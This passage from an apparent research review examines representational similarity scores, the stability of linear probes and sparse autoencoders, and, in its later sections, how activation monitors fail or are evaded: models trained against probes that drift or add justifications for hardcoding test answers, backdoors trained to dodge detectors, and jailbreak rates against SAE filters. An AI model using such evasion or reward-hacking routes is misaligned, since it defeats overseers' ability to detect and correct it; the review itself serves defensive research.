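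Trends in similarity scores can depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues limited unusually large activations before normalizing each vector. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the middle-layer trend for BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to -1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to -0.92 for neighbor overlap. A trend whose sign depends on this step is weak evidence for or against convergence, and Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether models converge in their overall geometry.

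### Neighbor overlap with millions of inputs

Neighbor overlap remains after calibration, but what it shows depends on how many inputs we search for neighbors. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a red sports car may be any other car. In a set of 15 million, the nearest neighbor in an image model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. The models can appear to agree on the small set just because it contains so few cars.

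In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pairs to 0.008 for 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches in the larger sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. But when k grew with the set, staying at 1 percent of its size, the overlap stayed about the same. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so the original evidence concerned broad categories.

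Shi and colleagues point out that a fixed number of nearest neighbors, k, spans shorter distances as the set grows, which explains at least part of the fall. In their tests with up to 16,384 images, the overlap between image and language models fell by about 33% each time the set doubled. It fell by about 14% for pairs of image models and about 1% for language models that differed only in their random seeds. The two groups seem to me to agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The larger set tests a finer scale, and at that scale two training runs of one language model still share neighbors, while an image model and a language model mostly don't.

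The evidence that similarity rises with model ability is also weaker than it first appeared. Koepke and colleagues found that with a million pairs and k = 10, more capable language models no longer matched DINOv2 better, although the trend returned when k was 1 percent of the set. When they repeated the original test with newer language models, those models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge but were not correspondingly more similar to DINOv2. The trend partly held when ability was measured by tests closer to next-word prediction.

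Measured by CKA, the similarity between image and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the similarity between two good image models. Measured by the rank correlation between all pairwise distances in the two representations, it reached only 51 to 58 percent. CKA is so much higher because the few largest directions dominate it, and the models agree best on those. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text can't fully explain the remaining gap.

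### Shared neighbors without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbor overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences. Its global score that ignores distances counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length.

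All 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than shuffled pairs, and the overlap generally rose with model size. When You et al. also required the lengths of shared links or neighbor distances to agree, the scores fell and the trend with size flattened. They conclude that models converge both locally and globally in their relations, but not in their distances. The neighbor score kept 85.6 percent of its original value under a mild requirement and 5.8 percent under a strict one. The strict requirement cuts a neighbor's contribution by almost two thirds if the two distances differ by just 1 percent, so a low score is unsurprising, and the flatter trend is better evidence that distances don't converge.

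Although the spanning tree connects all the inputs, it depends heavily on local structure. A standard method of building it adds links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. The link from an input to its nearest neighbor comes up before any other link to that input, so it always enters the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88 percent of the links shared by image and language models. This explains why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree score and ordinary neighbor overlap. The remaining shared links were usually more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they increase with model size.

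Shi and colleagues arrange these tests by strength. If two representations have the same distances up to an overall scale, they also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same neighbors and spanning trees. The reverse is false, as our rectangle shows. Its sides have lengths 2 and 6, and its diagonals about 6.3. If we multiply the second entry by 2.9, these become 5.8, 6 and 8.3. From every corner, the other three corners are still in the same order of distance, so neighbor overlap is 1 for every k. But CKA is

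(81 + 8.41) / (√82 × √(81 + 70.7)) ≈ 0.80.

Neighbor-based scores and CKA can differ widely for the same pair of networks. Suppose the representations of 1,024 inputs lie along a straight line in one network and are almost equally far apart in the other, with tiny differences that preserve the order of the distances. Each input then has the same nearest neighbors in both networks, but CKA is only about 1/√1,023, or 0.03.

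Trained image and language models, however, disagree substantially about which inputs are closer together, not just about how much closer. When Shi and colleagues tried to predict the distances in one model from those in the other, allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy.

### What a score implies about the compatible set

The 2026 measurements mostly compare image models with language models, which take different kinds of input and so can't behave identically at any grade. These measurements are evidence about which representations training produces, but not about how many representations are compatible with one behavior. Answering that second question requires similarity scores between networks that behave alike.

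A low score between two such networks shows that the compatible set is at least that wide, as measured by that score. Davari and colleagues showed this for networks with nearly equal accuracy, as did the accurate stitches with low CKA. Shi and colleagues studied a cleaner case, a two-layer linear network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer. With unlimited data, all runs that reach the lowest error compute the same function. But without a penalty on the weights, none of 500 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pairs reliably reached that level even with a few thousand examples. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that small weights determine the similarity matrix of a linear network.

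How much a low score matters for readers depends on its cause. If one input's representation has moved far away, CKA can be near zero even though a frozen probe still works on all the other inputs. If the whole representation has been stretched, as in the rectangle, refitting the probe makes it work again. Athanasiadis and colleagues likewise found that CKA could differ considerably from similarity measured by stitching when they calculated both on inputs made to produce identical representations in the sending network.

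A high similarity score only shows that two members of the compatible set are close together, so it does not limit how large the set can be. High scores across many training runs show that training under those conditions reaches a small part of the set, but the whole set may still be huge. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained image classifiers approached 1 as the networks were made wider, even though the extra units enlarge the compatible set. Some of this rise may be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe.

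## What probes and sparse autoencoders need to stay the same

A linear probe reads activations along a single direction, so it can keep working when most of a representation changes. It can also fail after a rotation that leaves similarity scores unchanged. Whether a probe or sparse autoencoder still works therefore depends on the kind of tool and the kind of change, and we can work out the answer for most combinations.

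### How a probe has to change

Suppose a probe computes the score w·h, and a change to the network replaces every activation vector h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A new probe w′ gives the old score on every input if w′·Ah = w·h. This requires Aᵀw′ = w, so

w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w.

For a rotation, the inverse transpose of A is A itself, so the probe rotates with the activations. But if rescaling makes a unit's activation ten times larger, the probe's weight for that unit must become ten times smaller.

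In the earlier linear network, we multiplied the hidden vectors by a matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1). By the formula, a probe for the old first entry must change from (1, 0) to (1, -9), and a probe for the old second entry from (0, 1) to (0, 10). These are also the rows of the network's new second layer, because a layer multiplies activations by weights, as a probe does. A change that preserves the network's function has to adjust the next layer, but it doesn't update the probe.

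If we keep the old probe, its score changes by (Aᵀw - w)·h. This is zero for every input if Aᵀw = w, as when the activations rotate around the probe's direction. Lee and Kondor extend this idea to sets of probes. If linear probes on two models can produce the same set of scores, the parts of the activations that affect those scores are related by an invertible linear map. The rest of the activations may have nothing in common.

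### Which changes break which readers

The table applies this reasoning to the six kinds of change in the compatible set. "Works" means some setting of the reader gives the old readings exactly, given enough data to find it. The SAE column compares the codes of the best possible SAE before and after the change.

| Change | Single neuron | Frozen linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe | Retrained SAE |
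|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Needs a new unit number | Can fail | Works | Works | Same codes |
| Rescaling units | Needs a new threshold | Can fail | Works | Works | Codes can change |
| Rotation | May have no replacement | Can fail | Works | Works | Same codes |
| Any invertible linear map | May have no replacement | Can fail | Works | Works | Codes can change |
| Added unused directions | Works | Works if the new entries get zero weight | Works | Works | Codes can change |
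| Nonlinear recoding | May have no replacement | Can fail | Can fail | Works | Codes can change |

A rule based on a single neuron is the most fragile under rotation. If two units vary independently and we rotate them by 45 degrees, each new unit is a mixture of both, so neither new unit alone is enough to recover the first old unit. A linear probe can still recover it by combining both new units.

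The refitted linear probe works in the first four rows because the formula always gives a suitable w′, but finding w′ may be harder than before. The probe (0, 10) magnifies noise just as the network's new second layer does, and a penalty on squared weights is 100 times as large for it as for the probe it replaces. Training with such a penalty on few examples may therefore produce a worse probe.

Added directions are harmless to a frozen probe only if they occupy new entries in the activation vector. A residual stream has a fixed number of entries, so any added direction has to share the existing ones. Suppose later layers ignore some direction, and a probe of length 1 has a cosine of 0.1 with it. Adding an activation of 30 along that direction changes the probe's score by 3, which could easily push the score across a threshold.

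Nonlinear recoding is the only change that can defeat a refitted linear probe. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes has a finite number of parameters that combine linearly, and every affine change of coordinates turns its members into other members, then it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1. The next step up includes products of two entries, and on a task about agreement between tokens, a simple probe of this kind beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUC across several sizes of Pythia. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

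### Why a linear map can change sparse codes

The earlier repair for an SAE after a rotation also works for any other invertible map A. The encoder becomes W_enc A⁻¹, the dictionary A W_dec, and the output constant A b_dec. The new encoder undoes A first, so every input gets the same code as before.

The converted SAE may no longer be the one that training would find. If the old SAE reconstructs an activation vector with error e, the converted SAE reconstructs the transformed vector with error Ae, where A is the linear map applied to the activations. A rotation preserves the length of every error, so the best SAE before the rotation is still the best afterward. Stretching lengthens some errors more than others, which can change which SAE is best. For example, suppose an SAE has the dictionary directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and may use only one of them per input. For the vector (3, 2), the best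 choice is the first direction, which leaves a squared error of 4 rather than 9. If we triple the second entry, the vector becomes (3, 6), and the first direction leaves a squared error of 36 while the second leaves only 9. The best choice is now the second direction, even though tripling an entry loses no information.

When A is known or can be estimated by running both networks on the same text, converting the old SAE is safer than training a new one because it keeps the meaning that researchers have attached to each entry.

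Added directions cause a different problem. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of each code. If k is 64 and an added direction uses one entry on every input, only 63 are left for the rest of the representation.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that the effect of nonlinear recoding depends on the type of SAE. Each entry of a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits a concept that such a boundary can separate from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, in which each entry has its own learned threshold. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. A recoding that bends a flat boundary could hide a concept from a ReLU SAE but not from a TopK SAE, or the reverse.

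### The least a layer has to carry

A refitted reader can recover only what the layer still contains, and behavior guarantees a minimum for some concepts. Let C be the concept, X the input, H the layer's activations and Y the output. The mutual information I(C; Y) is the average number of bits that seeing Y reveals about C. If everything that affects the output passes through the layer, then

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; H) ≤ I(C; X).

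Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Its left side depends only on the function and the inputs we consider, so it is the same lower bound for every network that computes the function. The right side is an upper bound that the inputs determine. Behavior alone doesn't determine where a layer falls between the two.

Suppose c is 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not, and r is an unrelated bit, such as whether the request is in English. All four combinations of c and r are equally likely. The network refuses exactly when c = 1, so its output gives one full bit of information about c. Every layer that all information from input to output must pass through therefore has to carry that bit.

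The inequality says nothing about the form in which a layer carries the bit. One network might store the pair (c, r). Another might store (a, r), where a is the XOR of c and r:

| c | r | First network stores | Second network stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

A linear probe reads c perfectly from the first network. In the second, the harmful requests sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the harmless ones, and the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right. The next layer can still compute c with two units, because ReLU(a + r) - 2 ReLU(a + r - 1) equals c in all four cases. A quadratic probe can also compute c, as a + r - 2ar.

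If the refusals match c only 90 percent of the time, for harmful and harmless requests alike, the floor drops to about 0.53 bits. The best possible predictor of c from the layer is still right at least 90 percent of the time, because it could run the remaining layers and use the network's answer. A network whose refusals match c only 10 percent of the time has the same floor, because reversing its answers would make them match 90 percent of the time.

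In a transformer, "layer" in this argument means the residual streams of all tokens together. In the middle of the network, the guarantee doesn't extend to a probe on a single token, because attention can move information between tokens. It does hold for a probe on the final token in the last layer, because that token's residual stream alone determines the next-token probabilities.

### When the outputs reveal nothing

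Suppose the same network answers every request, and its output depends only on r. The output then contains no information about c, so the floor is zero. The hidden layer may therefore keep c or drop it, as with the irrelevant input entry in the earlier linear example.

This is unfortunate for safety, because probes and sparse autoencoders are most useful for detecting what a model's behavior doesn't show. If a model always refuses harmful requests, developers can already tell from its refusals that it has detected them. They would gain more from a probe for something the outputs don't show, such as whether the model has recognized that it is being tested.

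Even when the floor is zero, trained models often hold far more information than their answers reveal. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared linear probes with the answers of six base language models and of the assistants made from them by post-training. In one task, the models had to judge whether statements were true, and some of the statements contained a negation. The probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models didn't use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that. In a second task, the models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers worse on average.

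Behavior can therefore change a lot while a concept stays readable. The distilled bird classifiers showed the opposite, keeping their accuracy but losing the birds' attributes. For a concept with a low floor, only testing the activations can show whether it is still readable.

The minimum information a network must carry also depends on the input. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger might reveal nothing about the misbehavior in its outputs on ordinary requests, but a great deal when the trigger appears. Two networks that compute the same function must therefore both carry information about the misbehavior when the trigger is present, but neither needs to carry any when it is absent.

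### Frozen probes without an adversary

When Braun and colleagues moved their linear networks between solutions, a frozen decoder soon failed. This is the simplest case of a decoder failing without an attack. The networks had only 16 hidden units, and the test took 100 small steps. Braun and colleagues chose the size of those steps, so the speed of the decline doesn't predict how fast a probe would fail on a real model. Neuroscientists have seen similar drift in several species, whose neural activity changes over time while behavior stays stable.

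Ordinary updates seem to disrupt probes much less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared frozen probes for harmful requests with probes refitted on each successor. The table gives the AUC on requests of a type absent from the probe's training data.

| Base model | Probe on base model | Distilled, frozen | Distilled, refitted | Chat model, frozen | Chat model, refitted |
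|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Refitting the probes helped in all eight cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.033. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation between the two classes, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angle of rotation. Part of the rotation was probably in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where (Aᵀw - w)·h is small. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. The activations of models that had gone through only reinforcement learning barely changed, with cosines of at least 0.9998 between old and new.

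The probes' ranking of requests carried over to the distilled models better than their threshold did. On a separate set of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent with the base models and 38 to 68 percent with the distilled ones. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase. Fixing it requires only a new threshold, not a new probe.

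Some of the stability may come from what the probes detect. On the separate set, a classifier given only the text had an AUC of 0.64, and the Llama probe had an AUC of only 0.67. A probe that mostly responds to alarming words should transfer easily, because any successor still has to represent the words in its input. Its transfer is therefore weak evidence about probes for subtler concepts. When Chen and colleagues moved probes between Pythia models, the results also varied by topic. Probes for programming languages and human languages did poorly until the researchers refitted them on the same features.

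The position in the prompt where a probe reads may matter too. Laubrock swapped internal states between versions of a model from before and after post-training. In the authorship task, from the middle layers on, swapping the states at positions after the text transferred the change in answers, while swapping the states of the text itself did not. This suggests that a frozen probe is safer on the user's words than at the position where the answer begins. Only two models had the checkpoints needed for this comparison, and in one of them the text states contributed in earlier layers.

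Frozen SAEs transfer well between some models and poorly between others. *Linear Probes Transfer* reviews earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85 percent of the chat version's next-word performance, compared with 99.01 percent for an SAE trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues later found that reconstructions were 7 to 8 percent worse across several model families, and that many entries were active on different inputs than before. An entry's old description could therefore be wrong even if the SAE still reconstructs the activations well.

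### SAEs from different random seeds

An SAE's features can change even when the network doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched each feature (a code entry with its encoder and dictionary directions) to its closest counterpart in the other SAE, and counted it as shared if the two encoder directions and the two dictionary directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of them, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

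The features that didn't recur often made sense. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a developer who searches one SAE for a worrying concept and doesn't find it has learned little, because an SAE trained with a different seed might have contained it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is higher than the 42 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because this study used smaller SAEs and a looser match based on dictionary directions alone. Features that almost never reappeared were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing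 a quarter as many features that almost always reappeared.

Together, the unstable features also spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues used a small simulation to show how this can happen. They built artificial activations from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of directions can be combined to build any vector in a plane, so different runs learn different features. This wouldn't affect a linear probe, which can read any direction in the plane directly.

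The type of SAE makes a large difference. In this table, stable features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable ones in at most 5 percent.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

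The ReLU SAE is the most stable and the least accurate, but the trade-off between stability and accuracy isn't strict, because the SAEs in the last two rows explain the same variance and differ considerably in stability. Longer training improved stability, but about 8 percent of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues improved it more by pooling features from many runs and building a new SAE from the most common ones. The new SAE kept almost all of the accuracy.

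### SAEs on random networks

Features that are easy to describe need not reflect anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then scored the description by how well a model could use it to recognize the tokens that activate the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. For smaller models, the trained networks scored more clearly above the random ones.

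The descriptions of the random networks are true, because a random network still carries information about which token it received, and most of its features respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but this doesn't happen in random ones. Recurrence across seeds is a better test, because the share of features that recurred collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2.

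In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the network, keeping either its directions or its activation patterns at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When used to edit facts in the model, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. If nearly random directions can score this close to trained ones, it's less surprising that different seeds produce different dictionaries. In a simulation with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, three of four SAE types found only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. The SAEs found mostly the most common features, which is a concern for safety because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text.

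### Ten dictionaries with the same effect

Different dictionaries can still support the same conclusion. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained ten SAEs from different seeds on the last hidden layer of an image classifier with ten classes, and each SAE learned a different dictionary. Flovik took the feature most associated with a class, such as "church", and weakened the classifier's weights in proportion to that feature's direction. As the edit grew stronger, accuracy on the class held steady and then collapsed, and the curves were nearly identical for all ten SAEs. The same classes were hardest to suppress with every SAE. When Flovik fine-tuned the classifier differently, other classes became the hardest, so the result seems to depend more on the network than on the dictionary.

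This was a favorable case because the classifier's output reveals the class almost perfectly. The floor for that concept is therefore close to its maximum, and every dictionary that reconstructs the last layer well has to capture it somehow. This guarantee doesn't hold for concepts that the outputs don't reveal. Repeating the experiment with such a concept, at a middle layer of a language model, would be a much harder test of whether the choice of dictionary matters.

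## Whether defenses that read activations hold up under pressure

Detection with a probe is harder when a person has a reason to avoid triggering it, or when training rewards the network for not triggering it. The freedom described in earlier sections seems to make evasion easy, because a network could behave the same way and change only the activations that the probe reads.

### From freedom to fragility

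The worry rests on three premises:

1. Many internal representations are compatible with one behavior.
2. A given reader recognizes a concept in only some of them.
3. Optimization that penalizes detection favors the others.

If all three hold, a reader under pressure should eventually fail while the unwanted behavior continues.

The first premise is true even at the strictest grade. Rotating the residual stream of Llama 3 8B changes its activations in more than eight million independent ways without changing its function. But if the unwanted behavior shows in the outputs, the layer must carry some information about it. This helps the defender, because the network can move or recode that information but can't delete it.

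Whether the second premise holds depends on the probe. A linear probe can detect a concept after any rotation if it is refitted, but a frozen probe can do so only if the rotation is small enough. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor still works when a concept's direction turns by about 50 degrees. A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions nearly always turns it much further, so a frozen probe fails on practically all the representations compatible with the same behavior.

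The frozen probes for harmful requests described earlier kept working on distilled models, so an update does not always break a probe, even though identical behavior leaves room for it to. Training starts from the old weights and takes small steps, so it stays near its starting point in the enormous set of networks that behave the same way. How far it moves has to be measured.

### Frozen probes after routine updates

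In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured this for four kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each update was a form of either quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, or LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
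|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | -0.002 to -0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | -0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | -0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization aims to preserve the function and usually preserves the activations too. Preserving the function isn't enough by itself, because a rotation can do that and still change the activations. The more important reason is probably that quantization changes each weight only slightly.

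Losses also depended heavily on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases, probes for harmful requests in 36 percent, and probes for whether a request calls for refusal in only 8 percent. Two other results from October 2026 show a similar spread. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, standard probes on Qwen2.5 3B lost about 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after small updates to the model's refusals. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, a probe on an image generator fell only from 0.96 to 0.94 after reinforcement learning.

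None of these updates penalized detection. A probe that fails after a model is trained to evade it might therefore have failed anyway, so an experiment needs a comparison run without the penalty to show whether the penalty caused the failure.

### Training with a detector

Taufeeque and colleagues made that comparison in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026). They used a coding environment in which models naturally learn to cheat by hardcoding the answers to test cases, and a probe that detects deception. The models' activations drifted until the probe no longer responded, whether or not training penalized detection. The penalty itself encouraged only a different kind of evasion, in which the model changed its text, typically by adding a justification for the cheating.

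The paper also proves that this is expected of policy gradient methods, which make highly rewarded replies more likely. A penalty in the reward affects which replies the model produces but doesn't directly change the activations that accompany a given reply.

The third premise is therefore too simple. A model can avoid a detection penalty by changing its activations, changing its text, or stopping the behavior. The argument that representational freedom makes these defenses fragile leaves out the last possibility, which is the one developers want.

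Taufeeque and colleagues got honest models when they combined a large enough detector penalty with strong KL regularization, which penalizes moving the output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The conference abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* describes this result as reliable. The combination probably works because cheating is penalized both for being detected and for departing from the reference, while solving the problem honestly incurs little of either penalty. The result covers tasks prone to one kind of cheating, so it doesn't show that the combination would work against other kinds of deception.

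*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) supports the more hopeful reading for two other concepts, harmfulness and dishonesty. Models quickly evaded probes that stayed frozen during training. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful compliance fell and honesty rose, and the versions they selected lost at most 5 percent of their general performance. New probes trained afterward detected both concepts about as well as probes on the original models did. However, the models rarely refused harmful requests and often answered a harmless reinterpretation instead, which is safer than complying but an odd behavior to train into a model.

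### When the original probe stops working

A probe can fail without the model hiding misbehavior. Fel and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with a probe for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended). When the probe's score served only as a reward, the probe's AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. When training could also adjust the activations directly through the score, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. Reward hacking also fell, and a refitted linear probe reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86.

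A probe's reliability therefore depends heavily on how the developer uses it in training. A probe that plays no part in training creates no pressure, though it can still drift. A probe used only for rewards seems to stay fairly reliable, and one that training can act on directly needs refitting.

Fel and colleagues write that under such training, a concept can move away from the probe's direction, disappear from the layer, or persist in a nonlinear form, as in the earlier network that stored harmfulness as the XOR of two entries. In image classifiers, they found that removing a concept's linear traces could leave nonlinear information that a quadratic probe recovered. They therefore recommend testing with probes of varying complexity before concluding that a concept is gone.

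They also tested a way to avoid the problem during training. A frozen copy of the original model reads the trained model's text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Because the copy's weights never change, the trained model can lower the probe's score only by changing its text. It could still evade the probe that way, but at the same level of usefulness, this method produced less harmful models than the continuously updated probes they tested. It also better preserved the ability to monitor the trained model.

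The probe's design also matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), probes that averaged over a reply or read only its last token became unreliable as replies grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a design that picks out the most relevant parts of the reply.

### Attacks through inputs and attacks through weights

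An attacker who uses a model through a website or programming interface can't change its weights. The network still assigns the same activations to each input, so the attacker can't use rotations, added neurons or any other change from one network to another. The attacker instead needs an input that makes this fixed network produce the harmful output along with activations that the reader misses. Whether such an input exists doesn't depend on the size of the compatible set.

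SAEs seem particularly vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny changes to an input can alter which concepts an SAE reads without notably affecting the model's activations. The fault lies in the SAE, since the model's representation barely changes. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probe designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

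An attacker who controls the weights has far more options. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a detector against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior) that had been trained to evade it. The detector caught every triggered input under moderate pressure, but under stronger pressure one of three kinds of backdoor partly evaded it. The detector combines evidence from all layers, and the researchers found this critical to its robustness. This makes sense in terms of compatible sets, because an attacker has to find a network that looks normal at every layer at once.

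### Placing a sparse autoencoder inside the model

An SAE can also filter activations instead of reading them. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (April 2026) replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of it, so later layers received only what the SAE could build from its dictionary. They did not change the model's weights, and the attackers had full access to the model and the SAE.

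Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make a model give harmful answers. In tests on six models, the median success rate fell from 55.0 to 19.05 percent for a gradient-based jailbreak and from 19.35 to 9.7 percent for a search-based one.

The protection depends on how sparse the codes are. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks prepared against the unprotected model succeeded 0.9 percent of the time with about 11 active features per token and 21.2 percent of the time with 310. The SAE's layer matters even more. With an SAE at layer 5, attacks succeeded 0.9 percent of the time, but the model also gave harmful answers to 12.2 percent of harmful requests that contained no attack, which is more than usual. At layer 35, attacks succeeded 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for the unprotected model. Saiyed and colleagues consider the middle layers the best compromise.

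The benefit was less clear for ready-made jailbreak prompts, which don't require access to the model's internals. Their average success rate fell from 23.2 to 16.0 percent according to one automated judge, but barely changed according to two others.

Saiyed and colleagues think the SAE creates a bottleneck that makes successful attacks harder to find. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the gradient-based attack made less progress and ended with a 31 percent higher loss on Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence that the search is harder, but harmful inputs may still exist that a better search method could find. The experiment also doesn't address the weakness that Li and colleagues found, because it didn't use the SAE's codes for detection.

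### Ways to narrow the freedom

A defender can update the tool that reads activations or restrict the model. Researchers have tested some of these methods as defenses, while support for others comes from theory and from experiments with different aims.

| Method | Basis for using it as a defense | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the reader on fresh labels | Tested after ordinary updates and after training against probes | Behavior missing from the labeled examples |
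| Keeping outputs close to a reference model | Tested together with a detector penalty | Large internal changes, in principle |
| Matching logits | Theory and distillation experiments | Layers before the last |
| Favoring solutions robust to noise in the weights | Theory and experiments on small networks | Rotations |

Refitting the probe is the repair with the best evidence. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels, which involved running the old and new models on the same text, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half the lost AUC. The probes for personal information regained nearly all of their original AUC of about 0.855.

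Neither repair is guaranteed to work under pressure. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), refitting monitors on a changed model's ordinary activations raised the detection rate only from 4.0 to 14.6 percent. Fresh labels may help little if they come from situations where the model behaves normally.

Developers can also build a reader that ignores some of this freedom. Relative representations describe an activation vector by its angles to the vectors of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Rotating the whole stream by R preserves these angles, because (Rh)·(Ra) = h·a for any activation vector h and anchor vector a. A probe that reads only the angles is therefore unaffected by the rotation, as long as the developer recomputes the anchor vectors with the new model. Stretching the stream can still change the angles. In *Relative Representations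 Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, probes of this kind lost less than 0.05 AUC on average in every update of Qwen2.5 3B, at most about half of what standard probes lost.

The theory of representations makes it harder to explain why KL regularization works, because two networks can have a small KL divergence and completely different activations, as the pentagon classifiers showed. The regularization probably helps by discouraging the bad behavior itself, and perhaps by keeping the weights near their starting point. Matching logits gives a stronger guarantee about activations, but only in the last layer.

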